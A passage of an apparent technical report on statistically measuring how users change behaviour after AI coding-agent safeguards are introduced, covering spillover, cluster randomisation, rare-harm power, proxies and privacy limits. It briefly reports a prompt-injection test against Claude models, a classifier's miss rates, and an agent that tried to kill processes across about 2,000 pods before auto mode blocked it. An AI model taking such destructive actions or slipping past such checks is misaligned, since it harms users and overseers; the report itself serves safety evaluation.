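The other studies have similar gaps. Yu and colleagues studied 400 of the 2,494 reviewers in the dataset, and people who disliked agents' code may have stopped before reaching ten reviews. Reagan and colleagues excluded one driver who made no motorway-type trips in the second half. They also suggest that some drivers tried the automation cautiously and then gave it up. If so, a growing share of driving time with Pilot Assist would come from people who trusted it, which would raise average distraction even if no individual became more distracted.

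Analysing only people who were active in both periods keeps the group constant, but the results apply only to those who stayed. A safeguard can also affect who stays. Someone who loses a week's work to a bad deletion may leave, while someone with a checkpoint recovers the files and carries on. The users who remain in each group may therefore be different kinds of people, even in a randomised trial.

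Counting everyone originally assigned to each group avoids this problem for measures of volume, because a user who has left delegates zero dangerous actions. It doesn't work for the share of tasks that are irreversible, which is undefined for a user with no tasks. The economist David Lee proposed a way to bound the effect in such cases. Suppose 1,000 users start in each group, and after three months 900 are still active with the safeguard and 800 without it. If the safeguard drove nobody away, it kept about 100 users who would otherwise have left, but the analyst doesn't know which ones.

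Removing the 100 riskiest users from the protected group gives the lowest possible average for the rest, and removing the 100 safest gives the highest. If these averages are 5.2 and 6.5 percent, and the unprotected group's average is 5.5 percent, the effect on people who would have stayed either way is between −0.3 and +1.0 percentage points. This range includes zero, so losing only one user in ten is enough to leave the direction of the response uncertain.

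## Effects that spread between colleagues

At work, a safeguard often changes the behaviour of people who don't have it, though the comparisons so far mostly assume that it doesn't. A developer who sees a colleague leave a sandboxed agent running overnight may start doing the same without a sandbox. Statisticians call this spillover, an effect of one person's treatment on someone else.

Spillover can happen through shared settings, even if nobody copies a colleague's habits. Anthropic describes a Claude Code settings file that a team can store with its code, giving everyone who downloads the project the same permission rules. If someone with a safeguard feels safe enough to add a rule allowing any Python command, colleagues without that safeguard get the rule too. It takes effect for each of them once they mark the project folder as trusted, and they can override it in a personal file.

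Some public projects share broad permission rules for agents, but this isn't common. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories with agent setups. It found settings that give broad permission to run commands in 2.5 percent of them, and skills that approve broad tool use in advance in 3.8 percent. The search favoured projects that advertise agent tools, and a file in a repository doesn't show that anyone ran an agent with it.

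Effects can also spread through code review. A reviewer who knows that a classifier checked the author's agent may skim the resulting code, even if the reviewer has never used an agent.

### A team of ten

In a hypothetical team of ten, each person delegates five irreversible tasks a month. The company gives a safeguard to five of the ten people, chosen at random. The table shows two possible outcomes.

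| | Tasks per user with the safeguard | Tasks per user without it | Apparent *k* | True *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues copy the new habits | 7 | 6 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| Colleagues pass on risky work | 6 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The true *k* compares a team in which everyone has the safeguard with a team in which nobody does. In the first row, the safeguard leads people to delegate two more irreversible tasks. Their colleagues in the comparison group copy half of that change, so the apparent effect is too small.

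In the second row, each person without the safeguard has handed one irreversible task to a colleague who has the safeguard. The team still delegates 50 in total, and nobody has become bolder. Each transfer counts twice in the comparison, once as a rise among people with the safeguard and once as a fall among those without it.

If a safeguard would leave 40 percent of harm when behaviour doesn't change, the estimated offset fraction would be 0.11 instead of 0.27 in the first case, and 0.33 instead of zero in the second. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample of such teams reduces either error.

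### How a coding agent spread at Microsoft

The best evidence that agent habits spread between colleagues is about adoption. Murphy-Hill et al. studied which Microsoft engineers started using Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. For each engineer who had not yet tried it, they calculated every week the share of that engineer's colleagues who had used it in the previous 14 days. They estimated how the odds of a first use varied with that share, controlling for the week, the division, and the engineer's seniority, earlier coding activity and earlier use of AI tools.

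| Colleagues who used the agent | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of people under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| A quarter or more of frequent review partners | +54% | Also higher |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |

Each figure compares engineers who had such colleagues using the agent with engineers who had none. Frequent review partners are colleagues who had exchanged at least three reviews with the engineer before the rollout. Engineers were counted as continuing if they used the agent on at least 5 of the first 14 days. A rise of 216 percent multiplies the odds by 3.16. If 2 percent of engineers with no exposure tried the agent in a given week (an invented figure), about 6 percent of those in the most exposed groups would.

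Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that they can't separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to cluster. A group working on command-line tools might all want a command-line agent, whether or not they talk to one another. A manager might also have told everyone to try it. The weaker association with review partners is a reason for caution. Engineers see their review partners' work, so if they were mainly copying what they saw, one might expect that association to be the strongest.

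None of these figures measures caution, since an engineer can start using an agent because colleagues use it and still read every command. But if adoption spreads between colleagues, analysts should allow for the possibility that ways of using agents spread too.

### Randomising whole teams

The simplest fix is to give the safeguard to everyone in some randomly chosen teams and to nobody in the others. In the copying example, protected teams would average seven irreversible tasks per person and unprotected teams five, which gives the correct *k* of 1.4. In the other example, both groups of teams would average five.

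Companies already run experiments that randomise whole groups. According to the registry entry for *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, a set of field experiments with GitHub Copilot, half of the teams at Microsoft were randomised as whole teams, so that either everyone on a team got access or no one did. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) describes how LinkedIn randomises tests of its business products by customer account or contract, so that everyone in an account has the same experience.

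The official team may be the wrong unit to randomise if people also work across teams. *Designing A/B tests in a collaboration network* (Yoon, 2018) explains how Google handled this for developers who share cloud projects. Google linked any two people who worked on the same project, then randomised each connected group as a whole. Yoon tested this method by simulating effects on Google's real user network. Randomising by project gave the most precise estimates, but they were biased. The 95 percent intervals missed the true effect even when each connected user passed on only 1/64 of it. Randomising connected groups removed any visible bias but gave wider intervals.

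This worked because Google's cloud customers don't share projects with each other, which leaves many small groups. Open-source developers would be harder to divide into separate groups, since a few people who contribute to many projects could link thousands of others into one group.

### The price in precision

Colleagues tend to behave alike, so 20 people from one team provide less information than 20 people from different companies. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* defines it as the share of all variation that lies between groups:

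$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between teams}}{\text{variance between teams} + \text{variance within teams}}$$

An experiment that randomises teams of *m* people needs more users than one that randomises individuals, by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With teams of 20 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. For the test with planted prompts, randomising by team would raise the number of users needed in each group from about 700 to about 2,030, or 102 teams.

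Recruiting more people from the same teams adds little information. When the correlation between teammates (ρ) is 0.1, a team of 20 provides as much information as about 7 independent users, a team of 200 provides as much as fewer than 10, and no team can provide more than 10 would. A company should therefore add teams, even small ones.

The correlation ρ also depends on the outcome. Review time may vary mostly between individuals within a team, which would make ρ low. If a team takes all its permission rules from one shared file, ρ for those rules is close to 1, and a team of 20 provides little more information about them than one person would. A software company should therefore calculate ρ separately for each outcome. It can do this from logs that predate the launch, whereas medical researchers often have to guess ρ before a trial.

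Randomising by whole organisation makes small effects even harder to detect, partly because organisations vary so much in size. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* reports that the smallest effect detectable in tests randomised by customer organisation was at least ten times as large as in user-level tests. For equal organisations of 100 people and a ρ of 0.1, the formula implies a factor of only about 3.3. A single huge customer can also skew the result, depending on which group it is assigned to.

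Microsoft recovered much of the lost precision by adjusting for each customer's earlier usage and capping extreme values. Capping is risky in a study of irreversible actions, because the few people who delegate most of these actions may be the ones who responded to the safeguard. Matching similar customers in pairs failed because it lost more than half of the data. Whenever one customer in a pair didn't use the product during the test, the analysts had to drop the other, and new customers had no partner.

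### Protecting part of a team

Randomising whole teams measures the combined effect of having the safeguard and working among people who have it. To separate the two, a company can first randomly choose what share of each team will get the safeguard, such as none, half or all, and then randomly choose which members get it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) sets out four effects that the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran defined for this design. The four effects for the invented team of ten are below, in irreversible tasks per person per month.

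| Effect | Comparison | If colleagues copy | If colleagues pass on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users with and without the safeguard in half-protected teams | 7 − 6 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Indirect | Users without it in half-protected teams, and users in unprotected teams | 6 − 5 = 1 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Total | Users with it in half-protected teams, and users in unprotected teams | 7 − 5 = 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
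| Overall | Everyone in half-protected teams, and users in unprotected teams | 6.5 − 5 = 1.5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

An ordinary user-level experiment measures only the direct effect. The negative indirect effect in the last column would show that work was moving between colleagues. To estimate the offset fraction after a full launch, the analyst also needs data from the fully protected teams, because the overall effect at 50 percent protection may differ from the effect at 100 percent.

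The usual analysis assumes that only the share of protected colleagues matters, not who they are. This is doubtful for agents, because a team leader who maintains the shared permission file surely has more influence than a new recruit. The averages remain valid without this assumption, according to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), but the analyst then needs another assumption to calculate a valid margin of error.

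Partial protection can also annoy people. Yoon gives the example of two developers on the same project when only one can see a new firewall option. A checkpoint saved in the background would cause less confusion than auto mode.

### Mapping who is exposed to whom

Users can also influence colleagues on other teams. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, use an exposure mapping, a rule that determines each person's exposure from everyone's assignment and the links between people. For an agent, two users might count as linked if they worked in the same repository or reviewed each other's code at least three times in the months before launch. Each user then has one of four exposures: both the user and at least one linked colleague have the safeguard, only the user has it, only linked colleagues have it, or none of them do.

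The analyst can't just compare the averages of these four groups. If half of all users get the safeguard at random, someone with one review partner has a 50 percent chance of having no protected partner, while someone with ten has about a 0.1 percent chance. The users with no protected partner are therefore almost all people who work with few others, and they may delegate different tasks than people with many partners do.

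Aronow and Samii solve this by weighting each person by one divided by the probability of the exposure they got. In their simulation on real school friendship networks, the true indirect effect was about 0.5 extra after-school activities per student. A simple comparison overstated it by 0.42, because students with more friends already did more activities. The weights become unstable when probabilities are tiny, so it helps to give the safeguard to fewer people. If only a tenth of users get it, the person with ten partners has a 35 percent chance of having no protected partner.

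They also applied the method to a real programme against conflict between pupils. The researchers randomly chose 28 of 56 middle schools, and then half of the eligible students in each chosen school. At the end of the year, students reported whether they wore the programme's wristband, which almost nobody did in the other schools. Taking part raised the share who reported wearing it by about 30 percentage points. Among students who didn't take part, having a friend who did raised the share by about 15 points, so comparing participants with those friends would have missed half of the effect.

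Carelessness may spread less easily than wristbands, because a wristband is meant to be seen and skimming a permission prompt is private. It may also spread through contact that no log records, such as a lunchtime demonstration. If the map leaves out such links, some people counted as unexposed will have been influenced, and copying will again make the effect look too small. The map should use links from before the launch, because the safeguard may change who reviews whose code.

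### One setting for a whole organisation

Many companies don't let employees choose their own settings. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that in Claude Code, an administrator's settings override user and project settings, except for a few where a stricter personal choice still applies. An administrator can also make Claude Code ignore every permission rule that users write.

If each organisation turns the safeguard on or off for all its employees, an analyst can estimate the combined effect by comparing organisations. But no employee with the safeguard works beside one without it, so the analyst can't separate the direct and indirect effects, however many organisations take part. With data from a single organisation, estimating even the combined effect requires predicting what would have happened without the safeguard.

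Permission rules set by an administrator are not evidence about individual employees. If an administrator feels reassured by a new sandbox and allows more commands, 5,000 employees may get broader permissions on the same day. This is risk compensation by one person, not 5,000 independent responses. The analyst can still learn about employees from the requests they write and any stricter settings they add.

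A company that wants to separate the effects can deliberately vary the policy between groups. Anthropic now lets Enterprise plan administrators give a group its own configuration, so they could choose the groups at random.

### Harm to people who never used the agent

The person who delegates a task isn't always the one who suffers when it goes wrong. If an agent's repair to invoicing software is faulty, a clerk in the accounts department may spend a week correcting bills. The clerk has no agent account, so the agent's telemetry contains nothing about that week. A count of harm among the agent's users would miss it, just as a count of deaths among car occupants would miss the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

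When one team's incidents can damage another team's work, a team-level experiment can show the opposite of a safeguard's true effect. In an invented example, two teams share code, and each causes eight incidents a month, all in its own work. After one team gets a safeguard, it causes ten, four of which damage the other team's work. If the other team still causes eight, then counting incidents by whose work they damaged gives six for the team with the safeguard and twelve for the other, so the safeguard appears to reduce incidents even though the team that got it now causes more.

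| Incidents a month | Team with the safeguard | Team without it |
|---|---|---|
| Counted where the damage occurs | 6 | 12 |
| Counted by the team that caused them | 10 | 8 |

In the first row, the safeguard appears to halve harm, but in the second, the protected team now causes a quarter more than before. To count incidents by the team that caused them, the company has to trace each one to the agent session that produced it, and then to the person who made the request. If it can't, it should randomise units large enough to contain both teams, so that most of the harm stays inside the unit that caused it. Customers and the public will still be outside any such unit, and the company may learn of harm to them only through complaints.

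## Rare severe harms and the signals that stand in for them

Even a company that can trace every serious incident to the request behind it may have too few incidents to compare. Suppose a pilot of 100,000 sessions with a new safeguard ends without a single severe harm. If each session independently has a probability *p* of severe harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

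$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a pilot with no severe harms in 100,000 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per 100,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 per 100,000 would take 300,000 sessions without a severe harm. If a comparison group of the same size also had no severe harms, the offset would remain unknown, because two rates between 0 and 3 per 100,000 can have any ratio.

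In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a test it had commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate for each model would be about 0.4 percent by the rule of three. But ten runs of the same injection probably have similar outcomes. If they always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent attempts, and the limit would be about 4 percent.

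The same models were also hard to attack without auto mode. In bypass mode, the average success rate was 0.09 percent, or 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. At that rate, another 2,160 attempts would produce no successes about one time in seven, so the lack of successful attacks in auto mode is weak evidence that auto mode itself made attacks less likely to succeed.

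### Sessions needed to detect a change

Now suppose an analyst wants to know whether severe harm has doubled from 1 to 2 per 100,000 sessions, with *n* sessions in each group. For rare events, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is close to $\sqrt{(p_0+p_1)/n}$. A test at the 5 percent level needs an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to get that far 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *n* gives

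$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_0+p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.00003}{0.00001^2} \approx 2.35 \text{ million}$$

These 2.35 million sessions per group would contain only about 24 severe harms in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a smaller rise of 20 percent, from 1 to 1.2 per 100,000 sessions, would take about 43 million sessions per group.

Detecting changes in more common events takes much less data. Detecting a rise in the irreversible share of actions from 0.8 to 0.9 percent takes about 132,000 actions per group, using the same formula with each *p* in the numerator replaced by *p*(1 − *p*).

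Both totals are correct only if observations are independent, but a user's sessions resemble one another, as do a user's actions. This correlation increases the required sample by a factor called the design effect, which also applies to teams. If each user contributes 50 sessions with a correlation of 0.02, the required number of sessions rises from 2.35 million to about 4.7 million. If each user contributes 1,000 actions with a correlation of 0.01, the required number of actions rises from 132,000 to about 1.45 million, which means 1,450 users per group instead of 132.

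### What makes a proxy valid

The irreversible share is a proxy, a frequent and measurable signal that analysts use in place of a harm too rare to count. A proxy must predict the harm, and the safeguard must not change the relationship between the proxy and the harm.

Road safety researchers have long used proxies for crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model used natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking went with about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1 percent more in California. Someone who applied Virginia's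 coefficient to California would therefore greatly overestimate the increase in crashes associated with hard braking.

The study also compares places rather than changes in driving. A junction where traffic merges at speed causes both braking and crashes, but that doesn't mean a driver who starts braking harder on the same road will crash more. An analyst studying a safeguard needs to know about that kind of change in behavior.

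The second condition is a bigger problem for safeguards. In this invented example, a classifier leads users to delegate more irreversible actions but stops 60 percent of the harm those actions would otherwise cause.

| Per million actions | Before the classifier | After the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Chance that one causes severe harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
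| Severe harms | 8 | 3.6 |

The proxy rises by 12.5 percent while harm falls by 55 percent. An analyst who kept using the old rate of 1 in 1,000 would predict nine harms and conclude that the classifier had increased harm.

The irreversible share is still a good measure of how users responded. If the number of actions stays the same, *k* is 1.125. If 40 percent of the harm would remain with unchanged behaviour, the offset fraction is about 0.08.

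Medicine has seen the opposite and more dangerous mistake. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a heart-rhythm disorder that often accompanies cardiac death. Regulators approved it on that basis, and later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging the danger in advance. For an agent safeguard, they become:

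- Could the safeguard affect harm other than through the proxy? If it works, it must, since it exists to stop dangerous actions from doing damage.
- Could something else cause both the proxy and the harm? People who run live systems delegate more irreversible actions and also have more to break.
- Could the safeguard change the proxy mainly among people for whom it has little to do with harm? Freelancers might start letting the agent send routine emails, while nearly all severe harm comes from a few database administrators.

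### Combining proxies in a surrogate index

A single proxy misses other kinds of response. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several proxies into one prediction of a long-term outcome, using two sets of data. An experiment records who got the treatment and what happened to the proxies, but ends too early to observe the outcome. Older records contain the proxies and the eventual outcome, but not the treatment. In the simplest, linear version, the analyst takes three steps:

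1. In the older records, regress severe harm over a year on the proxies from the first month. This gives a coefficient $\gamma_j$ for each proxy *j*.
2. In the experiment, measure the safeguard's effect $\tau_j$ on each proxy.
3. Multiply each effect by its coefficient and add the results, which gives $\sum_j \gamma_j \tau_j$.

The figures below are invented. Permission breadth is the share of 100 fixed sample actions that would run without a prompt under the user's own rules.

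| Proxy | Change in severe harms per 10,000 users a year, for each 1-point rise | Safeguard's effect on the proxy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an irreversible action | +2.0 | +1.5 points | +3.0 |
| Permission breadth | +0.3 | +4 points | +1.2 |
| Risky actions that the user reviews | −0.1 | −6 points | +0.6 |
| Total | | | +4.8 |

If users without the safeguard cause 20 severe harms per 10,000 a year, the index predicts 24.8 for users with it. That prediction is correct only under three assumptions. Let *W* be the treatment, *Y* the outcome, *S* the proxies, *X* what the analyst knew about each person beforehand, and *P* the dataset a person belongs to.

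- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same *X*, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy, $W \perp Y \mid S, X$: among people with the same proxies and background, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.
- Comparability, $P \perp Y \mid S, X$: the same proxies and background imply the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets.

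A working classifier violates the surrogacy assumption, because two users with identical habits will cause different amounts of harm if only one of them has it. The 24.8 estimates the harm these habits would cause without the classifier's protection, which is 1.24 times the usual amount. If the classifier leaves 40 percent of harm whatever the user's habits, actual harm is 9.9 instead of the 8 expected at unchanged behaviour, and the offset fraction is 0.16. The factor of 1.24 replaces *k* and includes lost care as well as riskier work. The review measure must exclude reviews that the product itself removed, or the total will include a change that didn't come from users' behaviour.

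For agents, it is also doubtful that the older records are comparable to current ones, since they come from people using older models. The method also requires enough severe harms in those records. A company with 30 severe harms on record can't estimate three coefficients with any precision.

Athey and colleagues prove that data arranged this way can't test the three assumptions together. They therefore tried the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of known results. The programme had raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Using only the first six quarters, the index predicted 6.1 points, while the raw effect over those quarters was 11.7. With one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so most of the apparent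 precision came from the assumption.

Technology companies have had mixed results with surrogate indices. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied product experiments at Netflix. It found that 79 percent of the launches an index recommended had a significant benefit after two months, but that the index recommended only 65 percent of the launches with such a benefit. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. They expected bias in indices built from historical correlations, and warned that the usual margins of error are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the assumptions. They also agreed that a company can't validate an index without running at least a few long experiments.

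Such an experiment would need millions of sessions to measure severe agent harm. A company could instead check the index against moderate harms, such as an hour of lost work, which are common enough to count. If the index tracks those, that would be some evidence that it also tracks severe harms, though severe harms may have different causes.

### Near misses

A near miss seems a more direct proxy, because something nearly went wrong. Blocked actions are the easiest near misses to count in agent logs. Anthropic reports an analysis by a team at Gusto, a technology company serving small businesses, that found an auto mode denial in roughly 10 percent of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. A count of denials can't show that the classifier is useful or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks, though Anthropic treats the figure as evidence of both.

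False alarms alone could raise the share of sessions with at least one denial. At the 0.4 percent false-positive rate that Anthropic measured, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one denial if errors are independent. With 52 actions, the chance is 19 percent. A team that ran longer sessions could therefore see this share almost double even if its work became no riskier.

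The number of blocked actions also depends on the agent's behaviour. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open-weight models the same requests in a simulated bank with a 1,000-dollar limit on transfers. On the plainest requests, Llama 3.1 attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63 percent of cases and Mistral 7B in none. A company that switched between these models would see its blocked actions rise or fall sharply even if its users' requests stayed the same.

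Companies also change how strict the classifier is. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an organisation can list the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. Denials would then fall even if users were taking more risk. Crash researchers have a similar difficulty. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that the same driving data yield different numbers of near-crashes depending on the threshold.

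To find how much of a change in denials is due to users, an analyst can run the same version of the classifier, with the same list of trusted systems, on stored actions from both periods. The analyst can also replay requests to account for changes in the agent.

If the safeguard is the undo feature itself, there is no earlier figure for undo use to compare with. Reverted changes in a shared code repository can be counted both before and after the feature is introduced. However, they may rise because checkpoints make experiments easier to abandon and people try more ideas, or fall because people no longer notice faults.

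### Reporting bias and severity

Incident reports depend even more on someone noticing. Anthropic's test set of 52 real dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set omits dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody questioned. If those are harder to spot than the ones in the set, the classifier's true miss rate may be higher than the 17 percent Anthropic measured.

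A safeguard can raise or lower the number of problems users report. Users who stop watching will report less, while a new "report a problem" button will bring in more reports of the same faults. Auditing a random sample of sessions from each group avoids the bias from these changes in reporting. Because severe harm is rare, auditors could check a larger share of the sessions that touched live systems, then weight the results to account for each session's chance of selection.

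The analyst also has to decide how much weight to give each harm. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which its computing cluster runs programs. Auto mode stopped it, but a simple count of denials would treat that block the same as one that wrongly stopped a test. Adding up severity scores isn't much better, as these invented figures show.

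| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms at severity 2 (cost $200 each) | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Harms at severity 7 (cost $50,000 each) | 2 | 1 | −50% |
| Sum of severity scores | 94 | 127 | +35% |
| Total cost | $108,000 | $62,000 | −43% |

The scores rank harms but don't measure their size, so adding them treats seven trivial accidents at severity 1 as equal to one deleted production database. Weighting incidents by cost is better, but a single severe incident then determines the result. The analyst should set the weights before launch and publish the counts at each severity level alongside the total.

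### Many measures and repeated looks

Using many imperfect measures also raises the risk of a false positive. If an analyst tests seven independent signals of supervision at the 5 percent level and none has changed, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is $1-0.95^7$, or about 30 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.7 percent here.

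Whether testing several measures requires a correction depends on the claim. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain Spotify's rule. Claiming that at least one measure changed requires a stricter threshold, but claiming that no measure worsened by more than a set tolerance doesn't, because every test has to succeed. That requirement also means the second claim needs more data. If each of seven independent tests has an 80 percent chance of success when nothing has worsened, all seven succeed only $0.8^7$, or 21 percent, of the time. Giving each test about 97 percent power raises the overall chance back to 80 percent. It's simpler to name one main outcome in advance, such as irreversible requests per user, and use the others to help explain why it changed.

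Checking the same measure repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches of data gives a false alarm about 14 percent of the time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested each one after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while tests designed for continuous monitoring kept the rate below 5 percent.

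A company can't responsibly wait six months before checking for harm, so it needs tests that account for early looks at the data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values that remain valid whenever the analyst decides to stop. The alternative is a group sequential design, which has a few planned looks and a stricter threshold at each. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard thresholds assume each new batch of data is independent of the last, but product measures are strongly correlated from day to day. Agent logs will have the same problem because the same people use the agents every day.

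### Equivalence tests

Users may have responded to a safeguard even if a study finds no significant change. These two invented studies both estimate *k* at 1.02 for a safeguard that would leave 40 percent of the harm if behaviour didn't change.

| | 90 percent interval for *k* | Offset fraction at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small study | 0.60 to 1.70 | 0.47 |
| Large study | 0.95 to 1.10 | 0.07 |

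Neither result is significant. In the small study, users could have cancelled nearly half of the safeguard's benefit, while the large study rules out an offset above 0.07. A report of a null result should always give this upper limit on the offset.

An equivalence test formalizes the same point by reversing the usual starting assumption. The analyst assumes that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and concludes that it is smaller only if the test rejects that assumption. The usual version runs two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against each margin, and both are significant when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the margins. If only extra risk matters, the test against the upper margin is enough. Schultzberg and colleagues call this a non-inferiority test, and Spotify uses it for measures that a product change mustn't damage.

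The margin should come from the decision at stake. Suppose a company would keep the safeguard unchanged as long as the offset fraction is below 0.10. Rearranging the formula for the offset gives the corresponding limit on *k*:

$$k = 1 + \frac{0.10 \times (1-r)}{r} = 1 + \frac{0.10 \times 0.6}{0.4} = 1.15$$

If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible and the number of actions stays constant, the test has to rule out a rise of 0.12 percentage points in that share. If users haven't responded at all, an 80 percent chance of ruling that out requires about 68,000 independent actions per group, before allowing for clustering.

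The limit also depends on *r*, which is an estimate. If the safeguard leaves 50 percent of harm instead of 40, the large study's upper limit for *k* corresponds to an offset of 0.10, not 0.07. The analyst should therefore calculate the limit for both the best estimate of *r* and its highest plausible value.

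## What privacy-protected data can and cannot show

To detect how people respond to a safeguard, an analyst needs detailed records of what they asked an agent to do, and those records may contain passwords, medical histories or plans for unreleased products. Providers have therefore built systems that analyze sessions without staff reading them. These systems' privacy protections also limit what an analyst can learn about risk compensation.

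### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system, in which language models do the reading:

1. A model reads each conversation and describes chosen attributes, such as the task, while leaving out private details. Ordinary code records simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
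3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
5. A model audits the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues used the auditing model to score 5,000 conversations at different stages of processing. It found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the individual descriptions and none of the group summaries. In a separate test, Clio assigned 94 percent of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the right topic. That accuracy may not carry over to harder judgements, such as whether a request was irreversible, so an analyst would have to test those separately.

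Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study their own questions using about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that layered protections like these can still leak private information, and argues that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

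### What each protection prevents

| Protection or limit | What the analyst loses | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping small groups | Rare risky tasks | Counting a broad category chosen in advance |
| Unlinked records | Each user's change after launch | Comparing randomly assigned groups |
| Short retention | Behaviour before launch | Saving simple labels before deleting the content |
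| Opt-in samples | The response of people who didn't opt in | An experiment among those who did |

Risk compensation may begin with a few people trying something new, and Clio hides patterns that involve so few people. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the minimum group size is 50 users, and the number asking an agent to delete production data rises from 30 to 45 after a launch. Neither group would appear in the results, despite the 50 percent rise. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents also left out groups with too few customers or tool calls. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimums substantially.

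A broad category avoids much of this problem. If 0.8 percent of 250,000 conversations included an irreversible request, those 2,000 conversations would be enough to report as a total, even if they covered hundreds of rare tasks. The analyst could see whether irreversible requests had become more common, but not which kinds had.

Unlinked records also make it harder to measure how users' behaviour changes. In the February study, Anthropic could link Claude Code sessions but not public API calls. Anthropic Insights draws a new random sample for each outside study, so researchers can compare averages before and after a launch but can't follow anyone across it. Changes in the mix of users can then distort the comparison, and unlinked samples are also less precise. When users' behaviour in the two periods has a correlation of 0.8, separate samples need five times as many users to match the precision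 of a study that follows the same people.

A randomised rollout doesn't need linked records, only a label on each record for the user's assigned group.

Retention limits can leave an analyst without a baseline. If a company deletes records after 30 days and the analyst starts work six weeks after launch, all the records from before launch are gone. Some providers may never hold the data for a baseline. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that keeps the data for detecting misuse in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Each customer could measure its own baseline, but Anthropic might be unable to combine the baselines of different customers.

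An opt-in sample can give a precise estimate that doesn't hold for all users. METR's sample came from individual Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It included conversations from before and after a model release, and the same design would suit a safeguard launch. But suppose, hypothetically, that 30 percent of users opt in and respond to a safeguard by 0.5 percentage points, while the rest respond by 0.1. The true average would be 0.22 points, less than half the sample's estimate.

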